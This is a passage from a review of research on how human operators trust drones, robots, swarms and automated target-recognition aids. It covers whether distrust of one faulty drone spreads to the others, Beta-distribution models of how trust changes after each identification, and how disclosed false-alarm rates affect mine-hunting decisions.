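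With 13 pilots, a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.6 standard deviations on either side of the observed change. A simple paired test would have an 80% chance of detecting a true change of about 0.85 standard deviations, but only about a 38% chance of detecting one of half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call medium-sized. A statistical model of the individual ratings would give somewhat different figures, but the small number of pilots would still limit its precision.

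The pull-down effect may also be inherently small. In the weighted-average model introduced with the four-drone experiment, *w* is the weight an operator gives to the average record of all the drones. If the faulty drone's record falls by D, the average of the four falls by D/4, so trust in each good drone falls by *w*D/4. Trust in the faulty drone falls by D(1 − 3*w*/4). At *w* = 0.5, each good drone loses one-fifth as much trust as the faulty one.

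Suppose the pilots gave half their weight to the group average and lowered their rating of the faulty drone by two points on the seven-point scale. Their ratings of the good drones would then fall by 0.4 points. If the changes varied between pilots with a standard deviation of one point, an experiment with 13 pilots would find a significant drop for the good drones only about a quarter of the time.

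The pilots still told the faulty drone apart from the others, so unlike Shaw's uninformed students, they were not giving all four the same rating. A very large pull-down would probably have shown up too. To make a good case that there was no pull-down, the researchers would have to choose the smallest change that would matter and show that the confidence interval lies within that limit. If the limit were 0.3 standard deviations and the observed change were exactly zero, this would take about 45 pilots.

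### Pairs of drones and pairs of robots

Jackson (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, a master's thesis at Old Dominion University. Participants monitored two drones flying to their goals while managing an automated collision-avoidance aid. Jackson set drone reliability at 60% or 90% and made the errors either false alarms or misses. The low-reliability drone led participants to trust and use a perfectly reliable drone less.

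The perfect component was therefore a drone, so the thesis matches the pilots' experiment more closely than it would if distrust had passed from a drone to a different kind of machine. The collision-avoidance aid was another task for the participants, and the finding does not concern it.

The effect should also be easier to detect with two drones than with four, because each drone makes up half of the average in a pair but only a quarter in a group of four. The same fault and the same *w* should therefore lower trust in a good drone twice as much in a pair. For *w* = 0.5, the model predicts trust in a perfect drone of 90% beside a 60% partner and 97.5% beside a 90% partner. Comparing those two conditions would understate the loss of trust, because even the better partner makes errors. Jackson's abstract gives the direction of the effects but not their size.

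An older experiment with ground robots does report how large the effects were, and its task was much closer to automated target recognition. In *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* (Ross, 2008), 329 people watched two video feeds from a search of an office building after a terrorist attack. Each five-second clip showed a terrorist, an unconscious civilian, a bomb or an empty room. An aid for each feed recommended an answer, and the participant made the final decision. Each aid was right either 95% or 75% of the time, and Ross did not tell participants which. In an earlier experiment, people working without an aid scored about 82% on a single feed, so the 95% aids were more accurate than unaided people and the 75% aids were less accurate.

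Some participants had two good aids, some had two poor ones and some had one of each. The groups with matched aids provide a baseline that many studies lack.

| | Partner equally reliable | Partner of the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the 95% aid (out of 9) | 7.07 | 6.84 |
| Trust in the 75% aid (out of 9) | 5.59 | 6.03 |
| Agreement with the 95% aid | 85% | 83% |
| Agreement with the 75% aid | 77% | 77% |

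Only two of these differences, the rise in trust in the poor aid and the fall in agreement with the good one, were statistically significant, and both only narrowly on one-sided tests. The gap in trust between good and poor aids was 1.48 points when people saw only one kind and 0.81 when they saw both, which corresponds to a *w* of about 0.45 in the weighted-average model. The gap in agreement shrank from eight points to six, a *w* of about 0.25. These are rough estimates from rounded averages, but they suggest that people merged the aids less in their behaviour than in their ratings.

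The effect also differed between groups. Ross told some participants that the aids were two earlier students, and others that they were two robots of the same type or of different types. A poor partner lowered trust in the good robot from 7.21 to 6.63 when the robots were the same type and from 7.34 to 6.64 when they were different types. Trust in the good "student" rose from 6.65 to 7.21, but not significantly. Combining the two robot groups gives a fall of about 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.8. Ross did not plan that combination, so it is weaker evidence than a result predicted in advance. Still, it suggests that distrust spread between robots, and that the overall average understates this because it includes the student group, where trust rose.

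### Swarms with damaged members

A swarm is a group of robots, often dozens or hundreds, in which each member follows simple rules about its neighbours, such as matching their direction. The operator steers the group rather than each robot separately.

Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, ran an online experiment in which each participant saw swarms with different shares of degraded members. Participants were less willing to rely on more degraded swarms, even after the researchers controlled for how many targets each swarm had found. They also rated these swarms as worse at staying together, avoiding obstacles, finding targets and exploring efficiently. Capiola and colleagues regard the lower willingness to rely and the lower ratings for finding targets and exploring as support for system-wide trust.

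This result differs from a pull-down among separate drones because participants rated the whole swarm and were not asked whether they still trusted its healthy members. The effect remained after controlling for targets found, so participants were reacting to more than the score. That need not be a mistake, because the question was whether to rely on the swarm, and a swarm that has lost half its members has less in reserve even if it still performs well.

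In a swarm, one robot's fault can also physically affect the others. *Trust-Aware Behavior Reflection for Robot Swarm Self-Healing* describes how faulty robots in a decentralised swarm pass incorrect information to the rest, which can send the swarm in the wrong direction or break it apart. An operator is therefore right to trust the healthy robots less after such a fault.

Other swarm studies suggest that people judge by what they can see. Nam, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms with Varied Levels*, found that operators judged a swarm by its physical characteristics because they could not clearly perceive how well it was performing. In a note in *Is something amiss?*, Capiola, Hamdan, Fox and colleagues (2021) report that participants intended to trust the swarms with the most degraded members least, even though those swarms had collected the most.

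People are not very good at estimating how much of a swarm is degraded either. The main experiment in *Is something amiss?* showed people 21 half-minute simulations with different shares of degraded members. The share affected their detection, estimates and confidence, but not in the linear way the researchers had expected. In *Detecting and classifying degradation in robotic swarms*, Bullock, Noyes and colleagues asked people to decide whether degraded behaviour came from faulty or malicious robots, and their accuracy depended on the kind of degradation.

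One swarm study found no significant effects, and it is useful to compare with the pilots' null result because it reports the averages. In *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions, Reliance Intentions*, Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues had 23 people each supervise a simulated swarm of 256 robots through six three-minute searches. One minute into each search, between 5% and 50% of the robots failed, and the participant could then change the swarm's direction once.

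Average willingness to rely on the swarm fell from 3.60 out of 5 when 5% of the robots were degraded to 3.22 when 50% were. Ratings of its trustworthiness fell from 3.67 to 3.09, and the average time before people intervened fell from 33 seconds to 14. All three changed in the direction that a loss of trust would predict, though not smoothly across the levels in between. The study reported no significant effect, but its sample was small because the pandemic had cut recruitment short. The effect size (eta squared) was 0.04 for each of the two ratings, and Hamdan and colleagues calculated that they could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 or larger. They describe the study as underpowered.

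Trust ratings in that experiment were almost unrelated to how soon people intervened (the correlations were −0.01 for trustworthiness and −0.10 for willingness to rely). Intervention time is hard to interpret as a measure of distrust, since a person may step in quickly to help a swarm they like, or wait because they don't know what to do. *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions* did report a link between ratings and behaviour. Its 32 participants supervised a drone swarm that recommended whether to collect possible targets, and trust accounted for part of the effect of the swarm's reliability on how they responded. When a swarm issues one recommendation from everything its drones have sensed, people are right to judge the swarm as a whole.

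### People who react in opposite ways

Most of these studies report the average reaction, which can hide the differences between individuals that Chung and Yang (2026) found. Purdue University's summary of their work lists three patterns: assimilation, in which a bad agent makes its partner look worse; contrast, in which it makes the partner look better; and no bias. The summary does not include percentages for the three patterns. Chung and Yang also examined how the patterns affected communication and team performance when the agents were mixed.

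In the weighted-average model, *w* is positive for assimilation, zero for separate judgement and negative for contrast. An experiment that reports only the mean estimates the average *w*, which can be near zero even if few people have a *w* of zero.

A non-significant average change in trust does not exclude the possibility that a faulty drone swayed individual pilots' judgement of the good ones. Suppose that six of 13 pilots lower their trust in the good drones by one point because of the faulty one, three raise it by one point and four don't change it. The mean change is −0.23 points, and a paired test gives a p-value of about 0.34, far from significance, even though the faulty drone affected nine of the 13 pilots. Nothing in the reports of the pilots' experiment suggests that this happened, but the average alone cannot rule it out.

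Sorting people into types carries the opposite danger, because ratings are noisy and some people will appear to show assimilation and others contrast even if nobody has a lasting tendency to do either. The evidence for types would be stronger if the same people showed the same pattern when tested again with different drones. An operator with a stable tendency could get a correction suited to it, but correcting for noise would only add error.

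### Why the results differ

The explanation that attracts most attention is that Lyons's pilots had expertise that the students lacked. Dolan suggests that their familiarity with operations helped them make finer judgements. This is plausible, but no novices flew the same scenarios, so the experiment can't separate the effect of expertise from that of everything else that was different about it. The pilots had long experience of flying but only six scenarios with these particular drones. Lee and Moray's participants, who also judged components separately, had no expert background but had days of practice with one simulated plant. If both results are sound, there may be more than one way for people to become able to judge components separately. A further question is whether training can provide a quicker way.

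The pilots also knew which drone had failed, because they had either spotted the lag themselves or heard about it from the air battle manager. The questionnaire then asked them to name the drone. Shaw's uninformed students had to work that out for themselves. In swarms, damage is visible but hard to connect to any particular loss of performance. Knowing which drone was at fault probably explains some of the difference between these results, but it can't explain all of it, because the informed students also knew which drone was inaccurate and still gave lower ratings to the perfect ones.

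The fault the pilots saw was also mild. The drone fell behind, but it caught up and could still carry out the strike. A wrong label can get a friendly vehicle attacked, and it may stay on the screen until someone checks it. If the lag barely reduced trust in the faulty drone, there was little distrust to spread. An easily noticed error can still reduce trust, however. In Ross's experiment, people were much less likely to accept a robot's next recommendation, even a correct one, after it had made an error on an easy clip than after an error on a hard one. Unlike a lag in formation, those errors were failures at the job the robot was there to do.

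Workload looks like a weaker explanation for the difference, because both groups were busy. Jackson's participants, whose distrust spread, had a second task, and the pilots had four drones to monitor and a strike to prepare.

Small samples could explain the null results without any difference between pilots and other people. The two clearest null results come from 13 and 23 people, and the swarm averages still leaned towards lower trust. The four-drone experiment had 161 participants and Ross's had 329, and even Ross found only small effects in the sample as a whole. The pilots could have had the same moderate tendency as Ross's participants to judge the drones as one, and the experiment would probably have missed it. For now, the pilots' result suggests that the pull-down effect is not overwhelming among experts, but it is weaker evidence that experts are free of it. Lyons told Dolan that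 the experiment with pilots was one study with a small sample and needed replication.

The existing studies differ in their participants' expertise, the fault, the simulator and the measure of behaviour. An informative next experiment would give pilots and students the same four drones, the same wrong target labels and the same warnings about which drone was faulty, then compare how often each group opened images from the good drones.

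### When distrust ought to spread

Drones that run the same recognition software may share its faults, so distrusting one drone because another made a mistake is not always a bias. A short calculation shows how much one drone's mistake should reduce trust in another.

Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that a recogniser has a fault that appears over snow. A recogniser with the fault mislabels 50% of the vehicles it sees there, and one without it mislabels 2%. Drone 1 then mislabels a vehicle in the snow. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a fault, where π is the probability beforehand and e₁ and e₀ are the error rates with and without the fault:

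P(fault | error) = πe₁ / [πe₁ + (1 − π)e₀]

The answer is about 74%. If drone 2 runs the same software, the operator should now expect it to mislabel about 37% of vehicles over snow, even though it has done nothing wrong itself. If its software is unrelated, the expected rate stays at about 7%, where it was before the mistake.

The operator may not know whether the drones share software. Even a 20% chance that they do raises drone 2's expected error rate from 7% to about 13%, which can change the right decision. An operator who identifies vehicles correctly 90% of the time after looking would do better to accept the drone's labels at a 7% error rate but check them at 13%, provided that checking takes little time or effort.

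The error over snow is a reason to check other drones' labels over snow, but only a weak reason to check them over desert. The operator's distrust should also fade if the checked labels are correct. If the operator checks five of drone 2's labels over snow and all five are right, the probability of a shared fault falls back to about 9%, roughly where it began. Checking more for a short time and then returning to normal can therefore be good calibration.

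How far distrust should spread depends on the cause of the problem. A dirty lens affects one drone, while fog affects every drone flying through it, whatever software each one runs. A weakness in the recogniser affects every drone with that version, perhaps including some that look nothing alike. Names such as SNAKE and LION indicate the type of aircraft, but two types can run the same recogniser, and two identical aircraft can run different versions. A lag in formation might reveal a fault in shared flight-control software, but it reveals almost nothing about how well any of the drones identifies targets.

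Ross's comparison of matching and different robots is the closest these experiments come to testing whether people reason this way. If they did, a poor robot should have reduced trust in its partner, and agreement with it, more when the two matched. Trust fell slightly less for matching robots (0.37 standard deviations) than for different ones (0.53), while agreement fell slightly more (0.31 against 0.21). With about 33 people in each group, neither difference is large enough to mean much. The robots' looks and descriptions also gave people only a hint about their software. A direct test would involve telling operators which drones share a recogniser, giving those drones the same fault, and measuring whether operators who see one fail check the others with that recogniser more closely.

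Shared faults matter for agreement between drones as well. If two drones each mislabel 10% of vehicles and their errors are independent, they will both be wrong about the same vehicle only 1% of the time. If *q* is the error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

*q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*)

If the drones' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both drones are wrong rises to 5.5%. With a correlation of 1 it is 10%, no better than a single drone. An operator who accepts "enemy" because a second drone agrees may be counting the same mistake twice. Someone who judges each drone strictly by its own record will not notice the overlap, because both records can look equally good.

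## How trust changes after each correct and wrong identification

Most of the experiments described so far collected trust ratings at the end of a task or scenario, so they cannot show how a single wrong label changes trust. X. Jessie Yang of the University of Michigan and co-authors instead asked people to rate their trust after every trial. In their simulation, one person steers four drones while judging their threat reports.

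### A rating after every trial

*Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation* (Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which each participant did 100 trials in about an hour, with threat detection that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. After each trial, participants rated how reliable the drones seemed, how much they trusted the automation and how confident they felt. Trust changed with experience and eventually settled, and the average of all a person's trust ratings summed up their trust better than a questionnaire at the end. Guo and Yang (2020) later reanalysed the ratings of 39 participants from this experiment in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*.

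*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) describes a later version of the task in more detail. Each trial lasted 10 seconds and began on a steering display, where the participant used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair. If the software detected a threat (a person in one of four photographs), a voice said "Danger". Otherwise it stayed silent. The participant could follow the software without checking or switch to the photographs. Switching took half a second each way, so a check used a tenth of the trial in addition to the time spent examining the photographs, and nobody was steering during the check.

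Each trial ended in a hit, a miss, a false alarm or a correct rejection. The two kinds of success need not raise trust equally, nor the two kinds of error lower it equally. A false alarm interrupts the steering, while a correct rejection makes no sound and gives the participant little to notice. Guo and Yang's analysis merges the four outcomes into success and failure, so it cannot show whether a false alarm lowers trust more than a miss does. Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues examined momentary changes in trust, and suggest that graded alarms may reduce the distrust that repeated false alarms cause.

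### The size of a single change

The same laboratory measured the effect of single successes and failures in a memory test without drones. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, showed 75 people 150 pictures. In each of 40 later trials, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before, saw the recommendation of an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

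| Own first answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A wrong recommendation lowered trust about three times as much as a correct one raised it. When participants had first chosen correctly, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 5.0 points if they switched to it and by 3.7 if they kept their answer. If the same holds for drones, an operator who opens the photograph and catches a mistake will lose less trust in the aid than one who acts on the mistake.

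Participants' trust also rose more when the aid corrected a mistake they had made (1.9 points) than when it agreed with their correct answer (1.2 points). People who find the images hard may therefore come to trust an aid fastest.

The aid's overall reliability had no significant effect on how much trust changed after a single correct or wrong identification. It affected trust by determining how often the aid failed. By the fortieth trial, trust ratings averaged 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 at 80% and 82 at 90%.

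### The Beta model

Guo and Yang turned this pattern into a model that predicts a person's next rating from the automation's record. It keeps two running totals, α for good experience and β for bad. After trial n, trust Tₙ follows a Beta distribution, a family of probability curves confined to values between 0 and 1:

Tₙ ~ Beta(αₙ, βₙ)

predicted trust = αₙ / (αₙ + βₙ)

Each correct identification adds a fixed amount s to α, and each wrong one adds a fixed amount f to β. (Guo and Yang write these as wˢ and wᶠ.) Before the first trial, α and β equal α₀ and β₀, which represent the trust a person brings to the task. The four numbers α₀, β₀, s and f describe one person, and the rest of the prediction comes from the drones' successes and failures.

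Suppose an operator has α = 8 and β = 2, so trust is 8/10 = 0.80. A failure with a weight of f = 3 raises β to 5, and trust falls to 8/13, or about 0.62. If each success has a weight of s = 1, the operator needs 12 in a row to get back to 0.80, because (8 + 12)/(8 + 12 + 5) = 20/25. In general, the number of successes that repair one failure is

(α/β) × (f/s)

High trust therefore takes longer to repair. An operator who starts at 0.90 needs 27 successes.

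An operator with more experience of the system loses less trust after a failure but needs just as many successes to regain it. With α = 80 and β = 20, trust is again 0.80, but the same failure lowers it only to 0.78. The operator still needs 12 successes to return to 0.80.

To test the model, Guo and Yang predicted each participant's ratings from the other 38 people's data, that participant's first 10 ratings and one further rating every 10 trials. The average error (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.072. Lee and Moray's older model, which computes trust from its previous value, task performance and recent faults, had an error of 0.101, and a third model, Optimo, had an error of 0.139. Optimo was at a disadvantage because it normally also uses the operator's interventions, but Guo and Yang gave all three models only the automation's performance.

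The model's error fell to 0.059 when it received a fresh trust rating every two trials and rose to 0.085 when it received one every 25. Guo and Yang did not compare their model with the simplest forecast, that trust will stay at the person's last rating. That forecast might have done quite well, since most participants' ratings settled down.

### Are people too hard on failures?

Researchers call the stronger effect of failures "negativity bias", but some of it would appear even if people gave successes and failures the same weight. If s = f = 1 and trust again starts from α = 8 and β = 2, a success raises trust by 1.8 percentage points and a failure lowers it by 7.3, because the failure is more surprising. For an unbiased observer whose trust matches a drone's real reliability r, a failure should move trust r/(1 − r) times as far as a success, which is 2.3 times at 70% reliability, four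 times at 80% and nine times at 90%.

The ratio of about three in the memory test is thus no evidence of bias by itself. Better evidence comes from the fitted weights, since Guo and Yang found that f was larger than s for most participants. It also shows in where trust ends up. If a drone's reliability never changes, the model's prediction settles at

rs / [rs + (1 − r)f]

When f and s are equal, trust settles at r, the drone's real reliability. When f is three times s, trust settles at 75% for a drone that is right 90% of the time, 57% for one that is right 80% of the time and 44% for one that is right 70% of the time. The final ratings in the memory test were also below the aid's real reliability, but by less. They would fit an f of roughly 1.4 to 2 times s. This estimate assumes that a trust rating can be read as a probability and that 40 trials were enough for trust to settle, and neither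 assumption is certain.

An operator who overweights failures in this way has poor calibration in Lee and See's sense, but not poor resolution. The operator rates every drone too low, but the gap between the ratings of the best and worst drones grows from 20 points to 31, so the operator could still pick out the drone to check first. Giving failures extra weight may even be sensible if trust means confidence that the drone will help the mission, since one wrong identification can do more harm than several correct ones do good.

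### Recovery, and errors that nobody notices

Trust usually recovers slowly after the automation fails. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) reports an automated-driving experiment in which participants rated their trust at each intersection. Trust fell sharply once participants saw the automation perform unreliably, then rose gradually over later intersections as long as nothing else went wrong.

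If a drone keeps making errors, the operator's trust may never fully recover. A drone that is right 80% of the time makes an average of four correct identifications for each wrong one. The operator in the example needs 12 correct identifications after an error to return to a trust level of 0.80, so the next error usually comes first. Trust drifts down to 0.57, where four correct identifications are enough to make up for one error.

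The model also implies that trust changes more slowly as experience accumulates. Suppose a drone flies into fog and is now right only half the time. Trust would fall from 0.80 to 0.60 after about three labels for the operator with α = 8 and β = 2, but only after about 29 for the one with α = 80 and β = 20. Ignoring an isolated error is sensible after a long good record, but slow-changing trust also makes a real change in accuracy harder to detect. Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model assumes constant ability.

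They also assume that the person learns straight away whether the automation was right. An operator who accepts a wrong label without opening the photograph often does not find out straight away. Suppose a drone is right 70% of the time, and the operator checks a quarter of its labels, catches every error among them and counts every unchecked label as a success. The drone then appears to be right 92.5% of the time. Even with a negativity bias that weights failures three times as heavily as successes, trust settles at 0.80, well above the true accuracy of 0.70, because the bias applies only to errors the operator sees. If that high trust leads the operator to check less, they find even fewer errors and trust rises further.

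### Separate drones and different people

Guo and Yang's participants rated the automation as a whole, so we cannot tell from their ratings whether one drone's errors lowered trust in another. *TIP* (2023) used a Beta-type model to follow trust in two drones separately, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%. Keeping a separate α and β for each drone also lets us describe the pull-down effect one error at a time. A failure could add f to the faulty drone's β and a fraction of f to the β of each of the others. If f is 3, the fraction is a fifth, and every drone starts at α = 8 and β = 2, trust falls by about 18 points in the faulty drone and about 4.5 in each of the others.

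The order of events may also affect trust. In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024), 80 people searched a grid for odd objects alongside software agents. Some agents reported every object they had found, and others only half or a fifth. When good and poor agents followed each other in quick succession, including earlier trials in a model moderately improved its predictions of trust. People may have judged each agent partly by what they had just seen a different one do.

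People also differ in how their trust changes over time. Guo and Yang sorted their participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" behaved roughly as the model predicts, "oscillators" gave trust ratings that kept swinging, and "disbelievers" gave low ratings throughout. One of the two sorting measures was the size of the model's prediction error, so the label "oscillator" partly reflects how poorly the model predicted a person's ratings. Some oscillators may have been reacting to something the model leaves out, such as whether an error was a miss or a false alarm.

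In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) found that slow recovery of trust is far from universal. They had 51 people supervise a simulated formation of robots searching for 30 survivors, with subtraction problems as a secondary task. Participants could widen the formation to search faster or narrow it to detect survivors more reliably, and they reported each rise or fall in their trust in steps of five percentage points. Their model uses one rule for how trust changes when the robots do better than expected and another for when they do worse.

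About a third of participants lost trust quickly and regained it slowly. Another 59% gained and lost trust at about the same speed, and 8%, or about four people, gained it quickly and lost it slowly. Williams and colleagues used the first full session to predict trust ratings in the second. Their largest errors were smaller when they modeled each group separately than when they used one model for everyone.

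The groups need to be interpreted cautiously because Williams and colleagues sorted people by how fast their trust changed, not by how strongly performance affected it. In the fitted model for the group that lost trust quickly, better recent performance slightly lowers trust, which makes little psychological sense. The robots' performance also rose and fell gradually as they found survivors, so a period of poor performance was not equivalent to a wrong identification.

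### When failures are frequent or severe

In *The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators’ Performance*, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 20 students steer a crosshair by hand throughout, while automation handled three other tasks: responding to warning lights and gauges, tuning radios and managing fuel. In each six-minute scenario, automation failed for one, two or three one-minute periods, and the failure affected one, two or all three automated tasks. A further scenario had no failures. The researchers later excluded one student because of poor eye-tracking data.

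More frequent and more severe failures both made steering worse, raised workload and lowered trust. Wang and colleagues measured the effects with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and shows how consistently the conditions ranked in the same order across participants. Frequency had the larger effect on steering (0.40, against 0.27 for severity), while severity had the larger effect on trust (0.51, against 0.30 for frequency). Frequent interruptions seem to have disrupted the students' work most, while a breakdown across several jobs seems to have most damaged their opinion of the automation.

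One period of failure lowered trust significantly, but a second and third made no significant further difference. For severity, trust fell when failures spread from one job to two, with no significant further fall at three. Wang and colleagues call this a plateau. With 19 people, the study could easily have failed to detect a smaller continued decline, which the Beta model predicts. Starting from α = 8 and β = 2, three failures in a row, each with a weight of 3, take trust from 0.80 to 0.62, 0.50 and 0.42, so each failure reduces trust by less than the one before.

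Wang and colleagues also conclude that failures raised workload by lowering trust. Their data fit that explanation, but the students rated trust and workload together after each scenario, so a hard six minutes could equally have lowered their trust. Failures could also have raised workload directly, because the students had to do the failed jobs by hand. They may have looked at those jobs in order to do them, so their eye movements do not show that they were verifying the automation. The simulation had no target recognition, so the experiment is better evidence of how operators cover for broken automation than of how they doubt its labels.

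### What operators do after an error

A correct or wrong identification may change how often someone supervising four drones verifies in the next few trials, how long each look lasts and how accurate the decisions are. These effects matter in practice, but very little published evidence covers those trials. The nearest result, Ross's finding about robots' errors on easy and hard clips, concerns agreement and doesn't show whether people looked longer or made better decisions.

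Trust ratings cannot fill the gap, because they can change without any change in checking. A rating moves by degrees, but an operator either opens a photograph or does not. Under the decision rule for when to check, an operator should open the photograph if the label's believed reliability is below some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and the operator uses trust as the estimate of reliability. The newcomer, whose trust falls from 0.80 to 0.62 after an error, starts checking and needs seven correct labels to get back to the threshold. The experienced operator, whose trust falls from 0.80 to 0.78 after the same error, does not start checking. A third operator's trust could move between 0.30 and 0.70 without affecting checking, because that whole range is below the threshold and the operator would check every label.

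The threshold for checking a drone can change. If steering becomes harder just as a drone makes a mistake, checking interferes more with steering, so the operator may sensibly check the drone less even while trusting it less. A single trust rating also combines trust in the drone's alarms with trust in its silence. After a run of false alarms, an operator could become better calibrated by checking more alarms and fewer silent trials, even if the average checking rate stayed the same.

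Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, warn against measuring trust with questionnaires alone, partly because people understand the questions differently. They suggest tracking trust during a mission through behaviour, such as how closely people and robots synchronise their movements. They have not tested their proposed framework as a whole on people.

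Du and colleagues' simulator logged the time of every switch between the steering and photograph displays, so researchers could look for changes in checking after errors without building anything new. They would need to compare each person's checking after errors with their own checking after correct identifications, because people who check more also discover more errors. They would also need to separate trials with an alarm from trials without one, and errors the participant noticed from errors they did not notice. But a detector that is right 90% of the time makes only about 10 errors in 100 trials, and dividing those into misses and false alarms leaves a handful of each per person.

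## Telling operators how often target recognition is wrong

An operator who sees only a few errors an hour will struggle to learn a recogniser's error rate from experience. One alternative is to tell the operator the rate beforehand. This requires choosing which measure to give, because the same software has an overall accuracy, a false-alarm rate, a miss rate and a predictive value for each label. Knocton and colleagues tested what happens when people learn the false-alarm rate.

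### A mine hunt with a disclosed false-alarm rate

Seventy students played a naval commander searching for mines in sonar images from a simulated uncrewed submarine. Half the images contained a digitally added mine. Students clicked on the mine or on a "no mine" button. In two blocks of 100 images, recognition software drew a box around anything it classed as a mine. One block used a low false-alarm setting and the other a high one. Students also did two blocks of 50 images without the software. They received feedback only during training.

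| Per 100 images | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mines with a box | 39 | 45 |
| Mines without a box | 11 | 5 |
| Empty images with a box | 6 | 12 |
| Empty images without a box | 44 | 38 |

The software was right on 83% of the images at both settings. Before each aided block, the experimenters told half the students whether the setting was high or low and what false-alarm rate to expect, 24% or 12%. They told the other half only that the software was imperfect and that its false-alarm rate could change.

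The script gave 24% and 12% as shares of all trials, but they were shares of the empty images, so a student who took the sentence literally would have expected twice as many false alarms as there were. As printed, the script also seems to pair the high setting with finding fewer mines, which is backwards, though this may be an error in the article. The script gave no figure for misses or overall accuracy.

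Informed students trusted the software modestly more (p = 0.04), with disclosure accounting for about 6% of the variation in trust. The setting made no significant difference to trust in either group.

Disclosure also affected how readily students reported a mine. Knocton and colleagues measured response bias, with a lower number meaning more willingness to say "mine". Uninformed students' bias fell from 1.12 at the low setting to 1.01 at the high one, so they reported mines more readily when the software did, although mines were no more common. Informed students' bias fell from 1.12 to 1.09, which was not a significant change.

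Applied to the software's own hits and false alarms, the same formula gives a shift of 0.49 between settings, so the uninformed students shifted a little over a fifth as much as the software. An ideal observer whose own sensitivity is about 2 and whose errors are independent of the software's would shift by only about 0.05 overall, because at the high setting a box is weaker evidence of a mine and the absence of a box is stronger evidence that there is none. The informed students' shift was close to that.

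None of this made the students better at finding mines. They averaged 70% correct in the first unaided block, 84% in the second, 81% with the software at its low setting and 82% at its high one. Disclosure had no significant effect on sensitivity or students' confidence in their own ability. Both measures were significantly lower at the high setting than in the second unaided block, even though students scored slightly higher at the high setting than at the low one. Practice may explain part of the gap, because the second unaided block came later in the session and the students were still learning the task.

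Still, the students might have done better with the software's help than they did, since they scored slightly below the software alone. The software was about as accurate as the students were unaided. Under the same assumptions as before, weighing each box or missing box against their own impression would have given them about 90% correct at either setting. Real errors probably overlap, so 90% is optimistic.

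Knocton and colleagues nevertheless recommend telling operators how many false alarms to expect. They argue that informed operators may pay closer attention to the boxes, treat them more cautiously when false alarms are frequent, and step in when a box looks wrong. They add that this could improve the joint performance of person and machine over time. The stable response bias is better evidence for their view than the higher trust, which is harder to count as a benefit because the software was no more accurate than the students and did not obviously warrant more trust.

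The experiment also used a single stream of images and showed every image whether it had a box or not, so participants never had to decide whether opening an image was worth making another drone wait. The results can therefore show how disclosure affects the weight people give to a label, but not how it affects their decisions to verify it.

### What a box is worth when mines are rare

In the mine hunt, 39 of the 45 boxes at the low setting held a mine, a positive predictive value of 87%. At the high setting, 45 of 57 did, or 79%. Both figures depend on half the images containing a mine. In real searches, however, naval operators commonly inspect entire sets of sonar data without finding a threat, according to Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*.

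Suppose one image in a hundred contains a mine and the software's hit and false-alarm rates stay the same. Then 100 out of 10,000 images contain mines.

| Per 10,000 images | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mines with a box | 78 | 90 |
| Mines without a box | 22 | 10 |
| False alarms | 1,188 | 2,376 |
| Boxes that hold a mine | 6.2% | 3.6% |
| Unboxed images that are empty | 99.7% | 99.9% |

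An operator who hears "a 12% false-alarm rate" may think that 12% of the boxes are wrong. That misreading did almost no harm in the mine hunt, where 13% of the boxes were wrong at the low setting and 21% at the high one, close to the disclosed rates of 12% and 24%. If only one image in a hundred contained a mine, 94% and 96% of the boxes would be wrong. An operator who trained on a set where half the images contained mines could still have the misunderstanding at sea, because nothing in training would have revealed it.

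Two drones with the same disclosed false-alarm rate can differ greatly in the share of their boxes that are real. Suppose both run this software at the low setting, one in a channel where a tenth of the images hold a mine and the other where one in a thousand does. Then 42% of the first drone's boxes are real, compared with 0.65% of the second's. An operator who judged the drones by their false-alarm rate would treat them alike.

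The operator in the one-in-a-hundred search meets about 15 false alarms for every boxed mine at the low setting, and 26 at the high one. The chance that the next 50 boxes are all false is 4% at the low setting and 16% at the high one. Knocton and colleagues describe the likely result as the "cry-wolf" effect, in which people start to ignore alerts, including correct ones. They also note that people comply less with alarms as their predictive value falls.

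Some of that is good calibration, because a box is nearly always false and acting on one without looking would usually be a mistake. But boxes are still worth checking, since a boxed image is about 24 times as likely to hold a mine as an unboxed one. Opening only the boxed images cuts the work from 10,000 images to 1,266 and still covers 78 of the 100 mines. If looking always revealed the truth, checking a box would be worthwhile whenever missing a mine was more than about 16 times as bad as having to do one check, or 27 times at the high setting, and missing a mine is much worse than that.

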